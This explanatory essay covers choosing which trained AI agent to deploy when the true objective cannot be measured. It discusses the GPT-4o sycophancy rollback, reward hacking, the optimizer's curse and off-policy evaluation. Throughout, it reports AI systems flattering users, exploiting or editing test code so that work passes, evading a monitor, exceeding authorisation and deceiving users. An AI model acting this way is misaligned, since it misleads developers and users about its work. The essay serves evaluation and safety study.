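# Choosing which trained agent to deploy when the true objective cannot be measured

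## The choice between trained agents, and what can be measured about them

Companies that train AI agents usually end up with several versions of the same agent, which may differ in size, in how long they were trained, or in what training rewarded. Machine learning researchers call choosing which version to deploy model selection. If the developer can measure the outcome it cares about, it can test every version and pick the best. The choice is harder when the developer cannot measure that outcome and has to rely on other evidence, such as test scores, user ratings, the opinion of expert testers, or records of what earlier agents did.

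### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced such a choice in April 2025, between a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and an older version already in service. It rolled out the new one on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a pattern called sycophancy. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

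OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the company ran on a model before launch:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be to its users.
- Expert testers talked with the model at length and judged whether it felt helpful, respectful and in line with the company's written account of how its models should behave.
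- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They looked mostly at harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and at its answers on matters such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some measures of hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow progress than to stop a release.
- A/B tests gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

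The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model. It has since called this the wrong decision.

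OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about models that turned out fine, so nobody can tell how informative their unease was. The case therefore does not quite support trusting expert testers over metrics. The A/B test is more instructive. The update had added a new reward signal to training, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test scored the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to collect approval would do well on such a test whether or not it served its users better.

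### Terms

A *candidate* is one of the trained agents the developer must choose among, and the *pool* is the set of all candidates. In April 2025 the pool had at least two members, the update and the version it was meant to replace. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, given what it has seen. A candidate's *true value* is how well it would do on the objective the developer cares about, averaged over deployment. A *proxy score* is any measurable quantity the developer uses in place of the true value, such as the number of tests passed or the share of replies that users rate highly.

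*Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy score through behaviour that does not serve the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives a formal definition using a set of policies and two reward functions (rules that assign a score to behaviour), one true and one proxy. The pair of reward functions is hackable on that set if it contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie in the proxy does not make the pair hackable, even if one of the tied policies is better under the true reward.

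Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, while the proxy counts clean rooms. Four possible robots score as follows.

| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3 | 5.5 |

The room-count proxy ranks the attic-and-bedroom robot above the kitchen robot, but the owner would rank it below, so the proxy is hackable on this pool. If the kitchen were worth 2 instead of 3, the proxy would be unhackable, even over every possible combination of rooms.

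Whether a pair of reward functions is unhackable depends heavily on the set of policies being compared. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant, and a constant function is useless for choosing between policies. Over any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists. A developer's pool of candidates is finite, so a flawed proxy may happen to rank them correctly, but it may stop doing so when another candidate is added.

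This is a strict standard, since a single reversed pair anywhere in the set is enough to fail it. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead measure hacking against a base policy. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, so that it is reasonable to optimise. A policy then counts as hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. In their traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true aim is short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition as a formula, in which a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy. The paper describes this as less strict than the 2022 definition. For a developer with an agent already in service, that agent is the obvious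 base policy. The GPT-4o update roughly fits, since users' ratings are a sensible thing to optimise and OpenAI itself judged the new model worse than the one it replaced.

*Proxy bias* is a candidate's expected proxy score minus its true value, with both on the same scale. (The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" for single outputs with the opposite sign, true minus proxy.) A bias that all candidates share doesn't affect selection, because it shifts every score equally, but differences in bias can change the ranking. If candidate A's true value is 5 points lower than candidate B's but its bias is 8 points larger, A's expected proxy score will be 3 points higher.

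### Why the true value is missing

Wang and colleagues describe true human preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe. When choosing an agent, it helps to separate three situations because they call for different remedies.

The true value may become known too late. Whether a person is better off a year after relying on a chatbot for personal advice can be measured, but the developer has to choose this month. Measuring the true value may also cost too much. An expert could review everything an agent did on a long programming job and judge whether the work was sound, but the developer can perhaps pay for dozens of such reviews and would need thousands to separate close candidates. Or nobody may be able to judge the work, because it is beyond the checkers' ability or because they cannot see the evidence they would need. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated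 argument that receive the same score from a flawed evaluator. If human checkers cannot tell the two apart either, more time or money will not help.

The April 2025 case was a mild instance of the first situation, since two days of real use were enough to reveal the problem. Some objectives seem unmeasurable only because nobody has built a test for them yet, which was partly true here too. Sycophancy could have been measured before launch, but OpenAI's launch process did not include a measure of it. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding one.

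### Why candidates from one training effort differ

There are good reasons to expect some candidates to hack more than others, which would make hacking relevant to the developer's choice.

The candidate agents may be checkpoints, which are copies of one agent saved at different moments in training. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Pan and colleagues (2022) in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who saved checkpoints during such a run would have both good agents and agents that exploit the proxy, and the exploiting agents would score higher on the proxy. Candidates may also differ in size, which matters because a more capable agent can find exploits that a weaker one misses.

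OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is direct evidence that the mix of rewards also matters. OpenAI combined several changes to the model that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Two candidates that differ only in how heavily training weighted user ratings could therefore differ considerably in how much they flatter users.

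The last factor is the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the agent's starting weights. Skalse and colleagues note that results in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, are often highly random, and that better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. One run could therefore plausibly find an exploit that another run, differing only in its seed, misses. Their work is theoretical, however, and they do not measure how often this happens.

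Models from one developer can behave very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions authorise. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These successive models were trained differently, so the gap within a single training effort may well be smaller.

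### Yardsticks for a selection method

A selection method uses whatever the developer can measure to rank the agents in the pool or pick a single winner. Researchers judge these methods by three criteria.

*Rank correlation* compares the method's ordering of the whole pool with the ordering by true value. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's version, for n candidates without ties, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of selection problems in which the method picks the candidate with the highest true value. *Selection regret* is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one.

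When room count is the selection method for the same four robots, two of them swap places relative to the true ranking, so Σd² is 2 and the rank correlation is 0.8. The method still picks the robot that cleans everything, so the regret is 0. If that robot is removed from the pool, the method picks the attic-and-bedroom robot, worth 2.5, over the kitchen robot, worth 3. The regret rises to 0.5 and the rank correlation falls to 0.5. The proxy is hackable on both pools, but it leads to a worse choice only on the smaller one.

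Rank correlation can mislead badly when a pool contains a hacker. Suppose a method puts nineteen of twenty candidates in exactly the right order but gives the highest score to the twentieth, which is the worst. The rank correlation is still 0.71, which many people would call respectable, but the developer deploys the worst agent. Top-1 accuracy catches this failure, but it also counts choosing a very close second-best candidate as a failure. Regret comes closest to measuring what the developer stands to lose.

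All three require the true value, so researchers can compute them only where they know it, typically in a simulated task or a benchmark with an answer key. A developer who knew the true value would not need a selection method. Every published success rate for such a method therefore comes from a setting that is easier, in this respect, than the one where a developer would rely on it.

### A decision the other way

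In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. The article also cites the Journal as reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, reports that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

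After the 2025 GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. By September 2026, it had an alignment evaluation that could stop a model before its own staff used it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work, along with evaluations by outside groups.

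It is harder to judge whether shelving the model was right than whether launching the GPT-4o update was wrong. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought shelving it was right but objected that a private company should not make such decisions. However, he relied on the test results, which are also proxy scores. OpenAI learned within days what the GPT-4o update was like in use because it had deployed it. A shelved model produces no such evidence, so a developer that rejects a good candidate may never find out.

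### The families of method

Several kinds of method try to improve on choosing the candidate with the highest score. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of what an earlier agent did to estimate how a candidate would have scored in its place. A *learned simulator* is a model of the users or the environment, built from data, in which the developer can run each candidate. *Surrogate* methods replace an outcome that arrives late with an early measurement that predicts it. Other methods need no outcome data to check the candidates. Some use signals from the training process, some measure how far a candidate's behaviour has moved from that of a *trusted agent*, which people have already checked and found acceptable, and others compare the answers of several models and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. Tests for reward hacking put a candidate in a situation where cheating would raise its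 score and the developer can see it happen. A developer with a little money can also buy a small number of true measurements, but then has to choose which candidates, and which pieces of their work, to measure.

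## Why the highest score can belong to a reward hacker

Choosing the candidate with the highest score can go wrong through luck or through bias, and the two need different remedies. A candidate's score is the sum of three quantities:

score = true value + proxy bias + noise

The noise comes from which tasks and runs happened to go into the score. It averages to zero over many repetitions, leaving the bias.

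Suppose candidate A is truly better than candidate B. B's expected score is still the higher of the two exactly when

bias of B − bias of A > true value of A − true value of B

B is wrongly chosen when its extra bias exceeds A's lead in true value. A bias that all candidates share cancels out, so a proxy can be badly miscalibrated yet harmless for selection, as Wahi (2026) shows in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) derives the same identity for errors in learned simulators. More data does not help with unequal biases, because four times as many tests halve the typical noise but leave the bias unchanged.

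### Four coding agents

Consider a developer with four agents that repair faults in software. The proxy score is the share of tasks on which an agent's change passes the visible tests, and the true value is the share on which the agent really repairs the fault. On each task an agent does one of three things:

- A careful repair passes the tests 80% of the time, and every pass is genuine.
- A quick repair passes 50% of the time, and every pass is genuine.
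- An exploit, such as code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, always passes and never repairs anything.

| Agent | Behaviour | Proxy score | True value | Proxy bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always careful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | Exploits on 30% of tasks, otherwise careful | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| C | Always quick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | Exploits on 10% of tasks, otherwise careful | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

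B's score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and its true value is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A developer who chooses by score deploys B, although A is best, and the selection regret is 0.24. By the rule above, B outscores A because its extra bias of 0.30 exceeds A's lead of 0.24 in true value. D also outscores A, because its extra bias is 0.10 and A's lead over it is 0.08.

The correlation between proxy score and true value across the four agents is 0.58, but it is positive only because C does badly on both measures. Among A, B and D the correlation is exactly −1, because when a careful agent cheats on another 10% of tasks, its score rises by 2 points and its true value falls by 8. A weak candidate can make a proxy look informative even when the proxy is misleading about the candidates that have a chance of winning.

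Hard tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an honest repair passes with probability p, and the agent exploits on a share e of tasks and always passes those. Its score is p + e(1 − p), and its true value is p(1 − e). Exploiting therefore raises the score whenever p is below 1. At e = 0.3, the gain is 15 points if p = 0.5 and 1.5 points if p = 0.95.

Testing the agents on more tasks makes the wrong choice more likely. If A and B each face 25 randomly drawn tasks, B scores higher about 65% of the time and ties with A another 13%. With 100 tasks each, B scores higher about 85% of the time, and with 400, about 99%.

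*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) describes a trained model much like the hypothetical Agent B. The model solved arithmetic puzzles and returned the code that checked its answers, while a monitor penalised the one kind of cheating the monitor could detect. The model stopped cheating in that way and instead deleted a rule from the checking code on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model was honest.

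### The optimizer's curse

Even if no candidate cheats, noise makes the highest score overstate that candidate's true value on average, because the candidate is probably good but has probably also been lucky. This happens even though each score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate.

*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises some figures from the 2006 decision analysis paper that named the curse, because the original simulation contained an error. In the corrected example, three options have estimates with independent noise of standard deviation 1. If all three have the same true value, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the average overstatement is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the overstatement is 0.21, and the best option has the highest estimate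 92% of the time. The original paper gave an overstatement of 0.22 for options 1 apart, so the overstatement shrinks much more slowly than first reported as the true values spread out.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that shows how the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. They study systems in which a language model proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps a change if it scores better on a small set of tasks, which amounts to model selection many times over. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and e that of the noise in each score. The scores then spread with standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). The highest of K scores lies on average κσ above the pool's mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. A fraction h² = s²/σ² of that lead is real and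 the rest is luck, which gives

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) σ κ

The full formula has one more term, for errors that all candidates share, and this averages zero on fresh tasks.

Suppose the candidates' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and each candidate runs 100 tasks. At a pass rate near 80%, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation of the measured scores, σ, is then 5 points, and h², the share of their variance that comes from true differences, is 0.36.

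| Candidates | κ | Real lead of the winner over the pool's average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.2 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 points | 8.0 points |

As the pool of agents grows, the highest score overstates the winner's true performance by more, but the winner is also better on average. If the only problem is noise of equal size in every agent's score, the developer should still choose the agent with the highest score, but expect its true performance to be lower than that score.

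Hu and Tang tested the formula on Qwen models that wrote four new versions of their instructions at a time, and used 600 separate tasks to measure the real effect. For changes accepted in the first round, before anything had been selected on the test set, scores from 16 tasks overstated the gain by an average of 9.1 points, and the formula gave 9.0. The formula was less accurate for individual settings, and in one case it gave 5.9 points when the real figure was 1.9. After many rounds on the same 16 tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

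GEPA, a published method for improving prompts, has the same problem. With 16 validation tasks from a set of bank customers' queries, GEPA's own score rose by 18.8 points, while the real improvement was 1.2 points. On a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose by 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original.

### What shrinkage corrects

If part of a high score is luck, a second measurement of the same candidate will tend to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the usual correction is to shrink each score toward the pool's average:

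corrected score = average + h² × (score − average)

In the example with h² = 0.36, a candidate that scored 10 points above average would get credit for 3.6 of those points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the winners' average advantage on 16 tasks was overestimated by 5.0 points, and simple shrinkage brought the estimate to within 0.6 points of the truth. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that reduced bias more than existing methods and gave more reliable error ranges in evaluations at Meta.

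The correction worked less well for whole runs. It removed most of the average overstatement, but errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points remained in particular settings. All the candidates shared these errors, so a correction based on differences between candidates cannot detect them. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 tasks that the loop had never used worked better, cutting the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

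When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage does not change the ranking, so the developer expects less but deploys the same candidate. The ranking can change if some candidates ran fewer tests, because their scores shrink more. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) make a similar criticism of corrections for the winner's curse. Those corrections improve the estimate of how good a policy is but do not help anyone find a better policy.

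Shrinkage cannot correct for bias that differs between agents. Suppose each of the four coding agents runs 10,000 tasks. The noise is then less than half a percentage point, h² is almost 1, and B's corrected score is still 0.86. The calculation treats any difference that persists across repeated tests as a difference in true value, and B passes by cheating as consistently as A passes by doing the work. Even if a developer knew all four true values and fitted the best straight line for predicting them from the scores, the line would have a slope of about 0.49. Because that slope is positive, the line would still rank B first.

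*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), by the same three authors, examines this split between noise and bias. Researchers often fit a model to past decisions, choose the policy with the best predicted outcome, and report the predicted gain. Using separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it removes the overstatement due to noise, but not the part due to a model of the wrong form. In the paper's simplest example, the true outcome rises steadily with the strength of a treatment, then drops to zero just before the maximum strength. A straight line fits almost all of the data well, but even with unlimited data it recommends the maximum strength, where the true outcome is zero.

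In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no policy could do better than random assignment, yet the usual method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Real refugee-matching programmes may still work, and after seeing the critique, one research group established gains with a method that does not depend on such a model. But of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains of this kind, 53 used the vulnerable approach.

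### When more optimisation makes things worse

Proxy bias also changes during training, as an agent moves toward whatever the proxy rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer) with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models on its predictions and used these as the proxies.

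The researchers optimised language models against these proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training on the proxy score changes the model itself. They measured how far the result had moved from the starting model as d = √KL, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, captures how much the probabilities of different answers have shifted. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward, relative to the starting model, followed these curves:

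- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, while the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The last checkpoint of a training run may therefore lie well past the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

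Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to proxies failing on unusual answers. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline, because they show that if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

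"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that increasing the optimised model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not widen the gap between proxy and true reward. This is weak reassurance about current agents, because the paper describes its models as too limited to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warns that its fitted curves might not hold for models that can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall,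 or fall and then rise, so an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or the permitted KL, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true objective and ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(log M) grows by only about 40%, so collecting more preference data raises the peak true reward slowly.

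### Selection as a route to reward hacking

Best-of-n sampling involves no training, but it can turn a mostly harmless model into a system that mostly returns exploits. Wahi treats selection as one of three routes to reward hacking, alongside changing a model's weights and rewriting its prompts. In Wahi's example, a model has five possible outputs. The most valuable has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.8, and appears in 16% of draws. Another has a true value of only 0.1 but the highest score, 1.0, and appears once in 200 draws. The average true value of a single draw is 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8 draws raises this to 0.68, but choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.29, and choosing from 1,000 lowers it to 0.10. If the scoring error instead favours the most common output, selection does harm even when n is small.

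Distance from the starting model therefore doesn't reliably indicate the danger. In a small example from Wahi, one set of policies reaches a KL of 0.28 from the starting model and another reaches only 0.013, but the nearer set contains the larger overestimate because it shifts probability toward the output that the proxy overrates. In his example for prompts, from a production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an AI judge gave to the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

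The same argument applies to trained agents as to outputs. Suppose 5% of training runs produce an agent like B and the rest produce agents like A. The probability that a pool contains at least one B is then about 19% for 4 agents, 56% for 16, and more than 99% for 100. With enough tests, a B gets the highest score whenever the pool contains one. A larger pool therefore gives a worse winner, unlike in the pure-noise case, where it improved the winner.

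How much this matters depends on how common exploits are and how the selection is made. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports a reassuring case, in which a second model repeatedly chose among an agent's possible next steps. A judge labelled only 17 of the 2,300 attempts that passed their tests as reward hacking, with fewer cases when the selector had 8 options per step (4 cases) than when it had 4 options (9 cases). But hacking was rare in these agents to begin with, and the selector chose single steps on its own judgement, whereas a developer who compares finished agents by their test scores selects directly on the number that an exploit raises.

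## Reweighting logged results: importance sampling and doubly robust estimates

A developer with an agent already in service usually has the records needed for off-policy evaluation, which show what that agent (the logging policy) did and how the work turned out. The approach is most attractive where running an untested candidate would be costly or risky, as in medicine, advertising and recommendation systems. The main technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to records of actions the candidate would have taken more often than the logging policy did, and less weight to those it would have taken less often.

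### The basic estimator

Each record holds a situation x, an action a and the reward r that followed. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a|x) the candidate's probability of doing so. With n records, the weight and the estimate are

w = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

estimate = (1/n) Σ w r

The logging policy takes action a in context x with probability π₀(a|x), and the estimator weights its reward by π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). The product of the probability and the weight is π(a|x), the probability that the candidate would take that action. Summing the rewards of all actions, each multiplied by π(a|x), gives the candidate's expected reward, so the estimator is unbiased.

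The argument requires coverage, meaning that the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. An action that never appears in the log cannot be reweighted. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) shows that the estimate then falls short, on average, by the reward the candidate would have earned from the missing actions.

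Suppose the developer of the four coding agents has a log from an older agent that chose at random on each task, making a careful repair 50% of the time, making a quick one 49% of the time and exploiting the tests 1% of the time. The log records whether the visible tests passed.

| Agent | Weight on careful | Weight on quick | Weight on exploit | Expected estimate | Standard error, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
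| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.4 | 0 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 2.04 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| D | 1.8 | 0 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

In expectation, the estimates equal the agents' proxy scores, because importance sampling is unbiased for whatever reward the log records, and this log records passed tests. B's true value is 0.56, but nothing in the calculation corrects the estimate towards it.

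The standard errors come from a variance formula in the same paper. For rewards of 0 or 1 in a single situation, the variance is

(1/n) [Σ π(a)² μ(a) / π₀(a) − V²]

where μ(a) is the expected reward of action a and V is the candidate's expected score. B's exploits contribute 0.3²/0.01 = 9 to a sum of 9.8, so almost all of the uncertainty about B comes from an action that the older agent took once in a hundred tasks.

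### Versions with less variance

The weights average 1 over many logs, but in any one log they may average much more or less. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by their actual total:

estimate = Σ w r / Σ w

This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards, whereas the plain version can produce a pass rate above 100%. The price is a small bias that disappears as the log grows. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare it with subtracting a baseline β from every reward:

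estimate = β + (1/n) Σ w (r − β)

They prove that with the best β this has a lower mean squared error than self-normalisation in large samples. For agent B with 1,000 logged tasks, their formulas give standard errors of 0.095 for the plain estimator, 0.018 for the self-normalised one and 0.013 for the best baseline.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a prediction r̂(x, a) of the reward for each action. For each record it computes

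Σₐ π(a|x) r̂(x, a) + w (r − r̂(x, a))

and then averages over the log. The first term is the candidate's predicted reward. The second corrects it, using the errors that the predictions made on the logged actions. If the weights are right, this correction cancels any error in the predictions on average. If the predictions are right, wrong weights do no harm, because they multiply errors that average zero. Good predictions also reduce the variance, since large weights then multiply small errors instead of whole rewards.

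Most agents take many steps on each task. The weight of a whole record is then the product of the ratios ρ = π/π₀ at every step, and the plain estimator multiplies this product by the total reward. The *per-decision* version multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot have influenced it:

Σₜ (ρ₁ ρ₂ … ρₜ) rₜ

Per-decision weighting usually reduces variance, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it does not always. Suppose every task gives a reward of +1 at the first step and −1 at the second. The total is always 0, so the plain estimator is exactly right every time, but the per-decision estimator weights the two rewards differently, so its estimate is noisy.

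Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the doubly robust estimator to many steps. Working backwards from the last step, it computes

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where sₜ is the state at step t, Q̂ is a prediction of all the reward still to come after an action, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the candidate's actions. (This leaves out the discounting of later rewards.) Setting Q̂ to zero gives back the per-decision version. Jiang and Li prove that their estimator is unbiased, but only if the candidate and the predictions both come from data other than the log used for the estimate. A developer that trained its candidates on the log therefore needs a separate one to evaluate them. Even perfect predictions remove only the variance that comes from the choice of actions. Randomness in the environment remains, and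 the weights still magnify it.

### The four agents in a log of 100 tasks

With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, a log of 100 tasks contains no exploit. The plain estimates then average 0.81 for A, 0.73 for D, 0.57 for B and 0.51 for C. These are very close to the true values, so the developer will usually choose A. This choice is right only by luck, because the plain estimator assigns zero reward to actions missing from the log, and the exploit happens to be worth nothing. It would also assign zero reward to a legitimate new repair technique that was missing from the log.

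Self-normalisation removes this accidental protection. A, B and D now all get the same estimate, about 0.80, because only the records of careful repairs have any weight. This amounts to assuming that the 30% of B's behaviour missing from the log works as well as the 70% that the log covers. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related danger in training, where a policy can raise its self-normalised estimate by moving towards actions outside the log.

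If the log contains one exploit, that record has a weight of 30 for B. The plain and self-normalised estimates for B both rise to about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for A. With two exploits, the plain estimate for B is about 1.15, which is an impossible pass rate, and the self-normalised estimate is 0.89.

Only about one in 23,000 logs of 1,000 tasks contains no exploit. The table shows how often each estimator ranks B above A.

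| Estimator | 100 logged tasks | 1,000 logged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 72% |
| Self-normalised | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Doubly robust, with accurate predicted pass rates | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More data makes the wrong choice more likely, and so does a better estimator. The doubly robust version does worst because it already predicts accurately that exploits pass the tests, even when none appear in the log. Without data on exploits, its estimate for B would depend on a guess at their pass rate. If that guess is g, B's estimate averages 0.56 + 0.3g, which exceeds A's whenever g is above 0.8.

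The error comes from the recorded reward. If reviewers had checked whether each logged change repaired the fault, so that exploits earned 0, the plain estimator would rank A above B in every log with at least one successful careful repair, because each such record has a weight of 2 for A and 1.4 for B. Even a small log is therefore valuable if it records a trustworthy outcome.

### Why long tasks break the method

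The example has one decision per task. With more decisions, the weights quickly become extreme. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time at every step, while the candidate picks them 60% and 40% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square is 1.04. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a record with H steps is 1.04 to the power H, which is about 7 for 50 steps, 50 for 100 steps and 2,600 for 200 steps.

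Statisticians measure the precision lost to unequal weights with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of records, n, when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one record has nearly all the weight. In this example, 1,000 records of 100 steps carry about as much information as 20 unweighted ones, and at 200 steps a few records determine the estimate.

The refinements have the same problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the per-decision estimator's mean squared error can grow at least as fast as 2 to the power H, and that the self-normalised estimator can need a similar number of records to cut its error by a constant factor. A simple case shows where such numbers come from. If a candidate always takes the same one of two actions, and the logged actions were chosen by coin toss, only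 one record in 2 to the power H matches the candidate at every step, or about one in a million for 20 steps.

For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, so even a short answer has hundreds. Several papers on training language models with text from older versions discuss this problem. *VESPO* (2026) describes the variance of the weights as exponential in the length of the answer, and *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the product of average squares used above. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that small shifts in each token's probability are enough for a few samples to dominate. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) measured the logarithm of the weight on 217,454 samples from a training run and found that its standard deviation grew roughly with the square root of length. If that logarithm is normally distributed, with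 variance σ²L for an answer of L tokens, the average squared weight is e^(σ²L).

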